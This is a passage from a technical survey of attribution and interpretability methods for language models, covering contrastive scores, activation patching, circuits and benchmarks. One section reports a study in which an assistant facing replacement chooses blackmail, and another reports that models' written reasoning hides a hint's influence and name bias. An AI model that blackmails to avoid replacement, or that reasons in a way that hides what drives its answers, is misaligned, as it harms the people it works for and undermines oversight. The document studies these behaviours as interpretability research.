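Philosophers call this arrangement preemption. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. Language models have components that act as backups in the same way. If both rocks hit at once, each is enough to break the bottle and neither is necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller knew of no case of overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Their effects more often add up, so removing one component still makes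 a measurable difference. Mueller suggests testing in both directions. Removing one mention of the red light changes nothing, but adding one to a statement that has none produces the error.

The relevant meaning depends on the operator's goal. To decide whether deleting a line would fix the summary, they need to know whether the line is necessary. If they worry that a planted instruction would also work in other documents, they need to know whether it is sufficient. To explain where this error came from, they need to know which tokens contributed to it.

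Few features of a real input are strictly necessary or sufficient for the output, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measure both as fractions. Necessity is how often changing a feature alone changes the output, and sufficiency is how often the output stays the same when the feature is kept and everything else varies. In their example, a model outputs 1 when $0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c \ge 0.5$, where each feature is 0 or 1. When all three are present, removing $a$ changes the output and removing $b$ does not. No feature is sufficient, but $a$ comes closer than $b$ because the output is 1 for three of the four inputs that contain $a$ and two of the four that contain $b$.

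They also tested the features ranked highest by SHAP and by LIME, which fits a linear model to altered inputs much as ContextCite does. On two of three datasets about income and credit, it was easier to change the prediction by altering features outside the top three than by altering the top three. These datasets were tables of personal data, not text, but the result suggests that a high score doesn't prove a feature is either necessary or sufficient for the output.

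### Why this token and not that one

An operator who asks about an output usually has an alternative in mind. If a summary begins "The second car drove through a" and continues with "red", the operator wants to know why the model produced "red" and not "green". Many input tokens make both words likely because they make a colour or an adjective likely, and those tokens don't help answer the question.

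Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, built such comparisons for text classifiers, which choose among a few labels. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. For token deletion, the score of input token $i$ becomes

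$$s_i^{*} = \bigl[z_{\text{red}}(x) - z_{\text{red}}(x_{-i})\bigr] - \bigl[z_{\text{green}}(x) - z_{\text{green}}(x_{-i})\bigr]$$

where $z$ is the logit. If deleting the "a" before the colour lowers both logits by 3, its score is 0. If deleting the mention of the red light lowers the logit of "red" by 2 and raises that of "green" by 1, its score is 3. The gradient methods work the same way, with $z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{green}}$ as the target.

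Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input gives the highest score to "from", which takes a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive version highlights "dog" when used to explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

A wider test used pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter (here "Katherine"). On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the predicted one. The result was weaker in a test where ten graduate students guessed which of two words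 GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The difference between the two versions is statistically significant but less than two percentage points.

Researchers still use contrastive scores. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On logic puzzles, the scores stayed concentrated on the relevant chain of facts even when the model chose the wrong option. A high score can therefore identify the evidence behind a decision without showing whether the model used it correctly.

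### Five choices behind a score

An operator has to specify more than the alternative. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the user has made five choices, which together form the contract: the score (the model quantity to explain), what to hold fixed, which output to explain, the generation process, and which features can receive credit.

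In Nguyen's main example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table shows two contracts for "noir", with the same model, text and attribution method.

| Choice | Prompt and prefix eligible | Only the prompt eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" |
| Held fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" |
| Output explained | "noir" | "noir" |
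| Generation process | one token after another | one token after another |
| Eligible features | English prompt and French prefix | English prompt |
| Most credit goes to | "Le chien est" | "black" |

When the French words are held fixed, the model still reads them, but the method neither blanks nor scores them. Both results are correct, given which tokens were scored. The French words help to predict that an adjective comes next, and "black" accounts for the adjective's meaning. An operator could also explain the whole French sentence at once by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and scoring only the prompt.

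Nguyen measured how much such choices matter on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with the first 120 questions from the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all zeros. Holding the generated prefix fixed reordered the prompt tokens: the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top fives shared a little over half of their tokens. Changing the score had a similar effect:

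| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising, because a higher log-probability always means a higher probability. The gradients are closely related too:

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

At any single input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by a factor of $p$, which is the same for every token, so gradient times input would rank the tokens identically for both. Integrated Gradients averages over a path on which $p$ changes, and the average for the probability gives more weight to the points where $p$ is high. Holding the prefix fixed changes the baseline, because the path then starts from an input that already contains the French words. Gradient times input uses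 only the real input, so it would give the prompt tokens the same scores whether or not the prefix is held fixed. Nguyen's correlations therefore apply to Integrated Gradients and can't be assumed to hold for other methods.

With a contrastive target, it doesn't matter whether we use logits or log-probabilities. The softmax probabilities of "red" and "green" have the same denominator, so $z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{green}}$ equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

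The experiments were also limited to answers of at most 16 tokens and to 120 of the 3,610 questions in the validation set. The contract does not specify which choices an operator should make, because those depend on what the operator wants to know.

### When the model switches experts

We can also hold fixed decisions made inside the model, such as the routing in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In place of a single MLP layer, OLMoE has many, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Along the path from the blank input to the real one, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump.

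Gradients don't capture jumps in the output. If an output rises steadily by 1 along the path and also jumps by 1 halfway, it changes by 2 in total, but the scores add up to 1 no matter how many points the software uses. This violates the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the total change.

On 60 of the questions, Nguyen compared the sum of the scores with the real change in the logit. With the router free to switch experts, the median gap was 56% of the change with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts chosen for the real input along the whole path, the gap fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. The drawback is that nearly blank inputs then pass through experts that the router might not have chosen for them. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models showed the same pattern. This makes the gap a less useful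 check for operators, because a large gap no longer means that more points would help.

Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that fixes the order in which it fills in tokens when generating text. On this model, the gap mostly shrank with more points, down to 13% with 2,048. This fits the idea that the generation process matters, but the two models also differ in size, design and training data.

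The OLMoE scores were still informative. Removing tokens in the order of their scores worked better than random order for 91% of the outputs, and restoring them in that order worked better for 78%. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). Nguyen points out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model, because the scores lack completeness. This removes a proof that the scores fail at the tasks in the theorem, but it is not evidence that they would succeed.

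### The self-attribution fallacy

When attribution could also go to the words OLMoE had already generated, those words received 29% of it on average, ignoring signs, and the question received 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and the chat-format markers received the remaining 36%. Much of that 36% went to the marker that opens the text, which attracts a lot of attention but carries no content.

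Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit for the model's own words as evidence about the prompt. An example is concluding that the question mattered less than what the model had already written. The scores are correct, but they explain only a single next token. For the witness summary, they might show that "red" depended mostly on "The second car ran a", and the operator might rule out the statement as the cause and start changing how the model generates text. Scores over the statement alone, with those five words held fixed, might instead identify a sentence in it that needs rewording.

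Holding the prefix fixed leaves out the influence that the prompt has through earlier output tokens. For example, the French adjective is "noir" and not "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt contained "dog". With "Le chien est" fixed, this influence of "dog" is not counted. For a long answer, most of the prompt's influence on the last sentence may pass through earlier sentences in this way.

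### Tracing influence back through the answer

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) propose CAGE, a method for recovering this indirect influence. CAGE uses any ordinary attribution method to score everything that precedes each generated token or sentence, including the model's own text. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the scores for each generated token or sentence add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph. It links only pieces of text, unlike the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which include features inside the model.

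Suppose the witness statement has one sentence about the red light and one about the green light, and the model writes a summary of three sentences. The shares, invented for this example, are:

| Generated sentence | Red-light sentence | Green-light sentence | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Summary 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |
| Summary 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

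Summary 3 contains the error. Counting only direct influence, the red-light sentence gets nothing. CAGE replaces the share of each summary sentence with the sources of that sentence. Summary 2 owes 0.6 to Summary 1, which in turn owes 0.8 to the red-light sentence, so the red light's total share in Summary 2 is

$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$$

and the green-light sentence has the other 0.42. For Summary 3, the red light's share is

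$$0 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.58 = 0.566$$

which leaves 0.434 for the green light. The sentence with no direct influence on the error turns out to have the larger share.

With the shares in a matrix $A$, one row for each piece of text, the same calculation for all pieces at once is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ influence through one intermediate piece, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because text can only depend on earlier text.

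Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured what fraction of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. This measure assumes that the model relied on all the original sentences about equally. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. With sentence deletion on Qwen 3 4B, for example, the fraction rose from 0.19 to 0.44, so more than half of the sentences were still outside the expected range. In another test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE's order was better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset.

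Dropping the negative scores loses useful information about the witness summary. The sentence about the green light should make "ran a red light" less likely, but if it does, CAGE records its direct influence as zero. When Walker and Ewetz kept negative scores and skipped the division, some totals grew very large and others cancelled out.

A more basic problem is that one step can influence the next, and that step the one after, without the first influencing the last. Mueller describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Multiplying the influence at each step would wrongly attribute the survival to the boulder. Similarly, a model could read a false figure in a document, write that it looks wrong, recalculate and get the right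 answer. CAGE may attribute that answer to the false figure, even though the model would have given it anyway. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

Newer methods change parts of this scheme. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, add up all the paths in models that read images as well as text, but weight each path by its length. In one picture, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest single path and 2nd by all paths together. *DeltaTrace* (October 2026) keeps the signs and gives each input token one score for its effect on the reasoning and answer together. On Qwen3-8B, it found relevant passages hidden in long irrelevant texts better than the other methods tested.

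### Running the reasoning again

An operator can also change the input and run the model again instead of multiplying shares. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes generation as a causal process that starts from the prompt and involves chance at every token. One new run therefore proves little, so the operator has to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs of each input.

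Deleting a sentence from the input can separate its direct influence on an output word from its influence through the words the model wrote earlier. Suppose a summary wrongly says "The second car ran a red light", and the input contains a sentence about a red light. If the operator deletes that sentence and has the model write 100 new summaries, the change in the error rate is the sentence's total effect. If the operator deletes it but keeps the summary's opening, "The second car ran a", the change in the probability of "red" as the next word is its direct effect on that word. If the error almost disappears from the new summaries but "red" stays just as likely after the old opening, the sentence had its effect through the summary's earlier words.

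Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply this idea to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For each sentence $S_i$ of the reasoning, they go back to the point just before it and have the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning and compare their answers with those that follow $S_i$:

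$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{a different sentence}) \,\Vert\, p(\text{answer} \mid S_i)\,\bigr]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and the reasoning before $S_i$ is the same for both distributions being compared. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten hard maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the answer than sentences that carried out calculations.

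In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. At first it is on course to answer 20, counting four digits for each 6. In its thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows that accuracy rises sharply at this sentence. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, doesn't detect this effect because the model has not done the conversion yet. That test gives most importance to the calculations, which are necessary for the answer but were already likely once the model had chosen its plan.

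Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. These changes correlated with the resampling results at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is natural because blocking attention measures direct influence, while resampling measures total influence. But blocking also puts the model in a situation unlike anything in its training, so the agreement between the two methods is not strong confirmation of either.

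A model may also write a removed idea again a few sentences later, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) keeps resampling until the idea no longer returns. The paper studies a scenario in which an AI assistant faces replacement and can blackmail the manager responsible. Removing sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. The reasons a model writes down may therefore have little effect on what it does.

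The reverse also happens, and it matters more for tracing an output to the prompt. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The wording of the reasoning therefore carried the hint's influence in a form a reader would not recognise. This fits the argument of *State over Tokens* (2025) that written reasoning stores the intermediate state of a computation and need not explain that computation when read as English.

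The team found a similar effect when Qwen3-8B judged job applications that differed only in the name. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black female and White male candidates, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. Reasoning models almost never mention such biases, so an operator who read only the reasoning would probably not learn that the name mattered.

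Resampling needs no access to the model's weights, only the ability to continue a partly written text. But it takes a lot of computation. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one solution would take about 14,400 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring, and suggest resampling only at selected sentences to save computation.

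## Crediting attention heads, neurons and other internal components

Instead of deleting or resampling a sentence, someone with the model's weights can keep the text fixed and change a value inside the model, such as the vector at one position after one layer. Activation patching replaces that value with one from a run on a different prompt, and the change in the output shows how much the value mattered.

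### Swapping one value

Much of this work uses sentences about who received something. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied such sentences in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their target was the logit difference

$$m = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

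which, like the contrastive scores for "red" and "green", ignores anything that raises both words equally. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, though it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

Patching needs a second prompt of the same length with a different answer. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer is "John". The experiment then takes three runs:

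1. Run the model on the original, or clean, prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the altered, or corrupted, prompt and record $m$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the vector at one layer and one position with the saved clean vector. Let the model compute everything after that as usual, and record $m$ again.

The share of the original difference that the swap restores is

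$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $m$ were 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after the swap, the swap would have restored 0.75.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little agreement among researchers on how to set up these experiments, and recommended the logit difference as the measure. The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because it has the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. In the example, both prompts call for a name, so a component that only signals "a name comes next" has nearly the same value in both runs and gets almost no credit. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding noise to the embeddings. Others prefer a second real prompt, arguing that every value they swap in is then one the model would actually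 compute.

### Following a name through the layers

Repeating the swap for every layer and position maps where the model stores the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the second name, so only a swap there has any effect, and it restores the whole difference. After the last layer, only the last position matters, because the model computes its logits from the vector there. In between, the information has to move from the second name to the final "to".

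In GPT-2 small, the main carriers are four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). Wang and colleagues found that these heads attend from the last position to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. A map of this model should therefore show the effect fading at the second "John" and growing at the last position around those layers. Token scores can't show this, because although they may be high for the second "John", they are the same whether the information moves in layer 2 or layer 10. On the map, a large effect at "to" in layer 9 reflects the information that has gathered at that position, not the word "to" itself.

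The direction of the swap also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads each copy one of the two mentions of the red light, and one copy is enough, each head looks decisive in the first test but irrelevant in the second.

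A swap can leave the output unchanged even when the patched vector contains relevant information, because the output may need two values at once. If the model writes "red" only when it has both the colour and the car, restoring the colour alone doesn't change the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for people outside the field, advises that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere, which is too simple for such cases.

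*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (November 2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss. For the simplest kind of connection, and outputs that are cubic polynomials of the patched values, it can't detect 30.0% of the possible dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. These figures match the share of polynomial terms that contain more than one variable, which is three of ten for a cubic in two variables. Patching several sites together can reveal these interactions, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

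Patching only one direction within a vector can also mislead researchers. *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching* reports that on the Mary-and-John task, such a patch inside an MLP layer can substantially change the predicted probabilities by activating a normally dormant pathway. Patching the whole layer has no such effect. A successful patch along one direction therefore doesn't prove that the model used that direction on the original prompt.

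### From single heads to a circuit

A head can affect the output directly, through what it writes at the last position, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Ordinary patching measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues separated them with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along the direct route to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the query of a later head. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names. The researchers started at the logits and found the heads that fed them, then the heads that fed those, and so on.

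The result is a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out the task. It has 26 heads in seven groups, and its main steps are:

- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and write down where.
- At the last position, the four heads in layers 7 and 8 (S-Inhibition heads) fetch this information. They use it to steer later heads away from "John".
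- Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (Name Mover heads) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues checked each step separately. The Name Movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and whatever name they attended to was among their top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the early heads pass on, the researchers replaced their output with output from sentences in which the repeated name pointed to a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect, which suggests that the early heads mostly pass on a position.

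The model copied its output from "Mary", and the second "John" determined which of the two names it copied. A list of token scores can rank both words highly without distinguishing these roles.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. When they put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" instead of an extra "Mary", the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

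Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average value preserved 87% of the logit difference. A harder test removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model, then compared the two. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by 3.09, almost as much as the full logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, and the model can't do the task if all of those after the first layer are removed. Finding the circuit took a lot of work for one sentence pattern in a small model, and an operator can't repeat that work for every odd summary.

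### Estimating patches with gradients

Much of the cost is in the number of runs. The Mary-and-John prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma, so patching each of the 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces them with an estimate. For a component with value $h$, the score is

$$s_h = \bigl(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}}\bigr)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

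with the gradient from the run that would receive the patch. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all components at once.

Attribution patching uses the same formula as classical attribution. If $h$ is a token's embedding, the corrupted value is zero and the gradient is taken on the clean run, the result is gradient times input. Averaging the gradient over steps between the corrupted and clean values gives a version of Integrated Gradients for components. Unlike in classical attribution, researchers use the formula to credit heads, neurons or connections as well as input tokens. They usually compare the prompt with another real prompt instead of a blank one, and they can check the highest-scoring components by actually patching them.

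In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that lead attribution patching to overlook components that matter, and proposed a correction for each. Like gradients on input tokens, attribution patching gives an estimate of 0 wherever the output is flat around the current value, even if an actual patch would change the output.

### Splitting the output into parts

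Some methods avoid the second prompt altogether. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the components wrote at the last position, the logit is a sum too. Leaving out rescaling, the logit of token $y$ is

$$z_y = w_y \cdot x_T^{0} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} w_y \cdot h_T^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} w_y \cdot m_T^{\ell}$$

where $x_T^0$ is the embedding at the last position, $h_T^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ wrote there and $m_T^{\ell}$ is what the MLP layer wrote. Reading off the terms is called direct logit attribution, and it takes one run. It finds the Name Movers easily, since they write "Mary" straight into the output. It can miss the S-Inhibition heads, whose main effect is on where the Name Movers look.

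To get from heads to input tokens, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, split each head's term further by the position it copied from. They then correct for the fact that a position in a middle layer no longer represents only its own token. Their method, ALTI-Logit, estimates what fraction of each vector comes from each input token and divides the credit accordingly. In their example, the next token is "time", and two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The token "upon" makes up half of the vector at one of these positions and a quarter at the other, so its contribution is

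$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit attributed this difference to "report", the word the verb must agree with. Token deletion and two gradient methods did not, and their results differed from one another. Over a larger set of grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit ranked the relevant word higher than those methods did. A simpler version without the correction for mixing did about as well, except when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

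These tests assume that the model follows the rule a grammarian would use, which it might not. Some evidence suggests that it does, because when GPT-2 XL chose the wrong form, the relevant word had usually contributed less. The token scores also cover only what attention adds to the logit, leaving the MLP layers' contribution at the last position as a separate term.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh, 2023) splits the final vector into one part per input token, including what the MLP layers contribute. The parts add up exactly to the final vector, and subtracting one of them gives a new probability for the next word without running the model again. By this measure, models rely most on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical links or on words that refer to the same thing. Subtracting a token's part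 leaves the attention weights as they were with the token present, so the calculation can't show how the heads would have distributed their attention without it.

Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace information flow routes backwards through the model. They count a connection as important if one component's output is close to the whole vector that the next component reads. This measure doesn't depend on the word being predicted, so the scores are the same whether an operator asks why the model wrote "red" or why it didn't write "green".

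### UNPACK

A newer method from May 2026 tries to produce component scores, routes and token scores from the same calculation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start UNPACK with direct logit attribution and then hand each component's credit down. If an attention head at position $i$ has credit $I$, position $j$ receives

$$I_j = I\,\frac{A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot d}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,(x_k W_V W_O)\cdot d}$$

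where $d$ is the direction that raises the target at the output, and further down the direction in which the attention layer wrote. A position thus gets credit for what the head copied from it, and a high attention weight on a nearly empty vector earns little. An MLP layer divides its credit among its neurons in the same way.

The credit then passes to the earlier components that produced these values. A head's credit divides equally among the query, the key and the copied value, so components that only influenced where the head attended also get a share. The steps repeat until all credit has reached the embeddings. When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become extremely large, so UNPACK sets a lower limit on the denominator's absolute value. Without this limit, the token scores did no better than chance in a small test.

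UNPACK recovered much of the Mary-and-John circuit from single runs, without the prompts that Wang and colleagues had designed for path patching. Among heads above layer 0, an S-Inhibition head ranked first by the median for influence on the Name Movers' queries, and at least one S-Inhibition head appeared in every trial. Chen and colleagues also scored how strongly components feed later ones, and compared these scores with the damage from cutting those links. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between scores and damage within layers was between 0.72 and 0.96.

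To test the rankings of input tokens, they used GPT-2 small and 300 short sentences. They set the token embeddings to zero one after another, once starting with the highest-scoring token and once with the lowest, and tracked the probability of the model's original next word. A wider gap between the two probability curves meant a better ranking.

| Method | Average gap | Sentences with a positive gap |
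|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information flow routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

UNPACK is only slightly ahead of information flow routes, whose scores don't depend on the predicted word. Evidently a method can do well on this test by finding tokens that matter for almost any prediction. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain why the model chose one word over another.

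A test with the wrong name as the target is more specific. If we ask what supports "John" as the answer, the first "John" should get credit for supplying the name, while the second should get less because it triggers the heads that suppress that answer. UNPACK gave 22.2% of the total positive credit to the first "John" and 7.3% to the second. The contrast was larger with AttnLRP (43.7% and 2.1%) and smaller with information flow routes (11.2% and 4.8%). Nobody knows the correct percentages, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the size of the contrast doesn't tell us which method is best.

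### When contribution and effect disagree

A component can contribute a lot to an output that would hardly change without it. Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover heads at once, which write the answer, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in the model had compensated. This is called self-repair, and it is a case of preemption, where a backup cause would produce the effect if the actual cause were absent.

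The researchers identified the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the removal. Four had already behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two behaved in other ways. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so encourages it to develop backups, but they did not test this.

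Direct logit attribution shows that the Name Movers supply "Mary", but removing them has little effect on the output because backup heads take over. To stop the model from producing the word, an operator has to disable the backups as well. Path patching found the Name Movers despite the backups because it changed only the direct route to the logits and left the other heads as they were.

Contributions can also mislead when there is no backup. UNPACK assigned high credit to components in layer 0 on almost every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the Mary-and-John sentences with versions in which no name is repeated, which removes the task. Components from the known circuit then appeared much less often among the influences on later heads, by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6. The layer-0 components appeared as often as before. They seem to act like a constant that the model adds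 whatever the task, so their contributions are large but uninformative. Showing this required a second set of prompts, although the method was meant to work without one.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks. The tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models run from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the components or connections of a model, and the benchmark keeps only the top ones, from 0.1% up to 100%, while setting the others to their values on a corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

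$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Two scores summarise $f$ over all circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR suits a search for the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD suits an explanation of everything the model does, including behaviour nobody wants. An operator with a faulty summary is closer to the latter case. These are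 some CMD scores for the Mary-and-John task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

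Patching every connection took too long on the two larger models. On Qwen it did much worse than its approximations, which is odd because patching measures each effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because of the running time. They also note that the effects of single connections don't reliably predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes did worse than a random order on Gemma and Llama on this task, although they beat it on most of the benchmark's other tasks.

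*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. A method that ranks them near the top has correctly identified their influence, but a small circuit that contains them will have low faithfulness.

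A separate track of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. The best method overall learned its directions from examples labelled with that quantity. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train without such labels, did no better than plain neurons.

### Learning the order

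Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, does not measure components one at a time. It gives each component $h$ a trainable score $s_h$, and turns the scores into a mask:

$$\alpha_h = \sigma(s_h + c_k), \qquad \sum_h \alpha_h = k$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function with values between 0 and 1, $k$ is the random budget for that training step, and the method chooses $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to $k$. A component keeps the fraction $\alpha_h$ of its value, and the rest comes from the run on the other prompt. Raising the budget raises every $\alpha_h$, so the components kept in a small circuit are also in every larger one, like the nesting dolls the method is named after. The method therefore produces one ordering of components for all circuit sizes.

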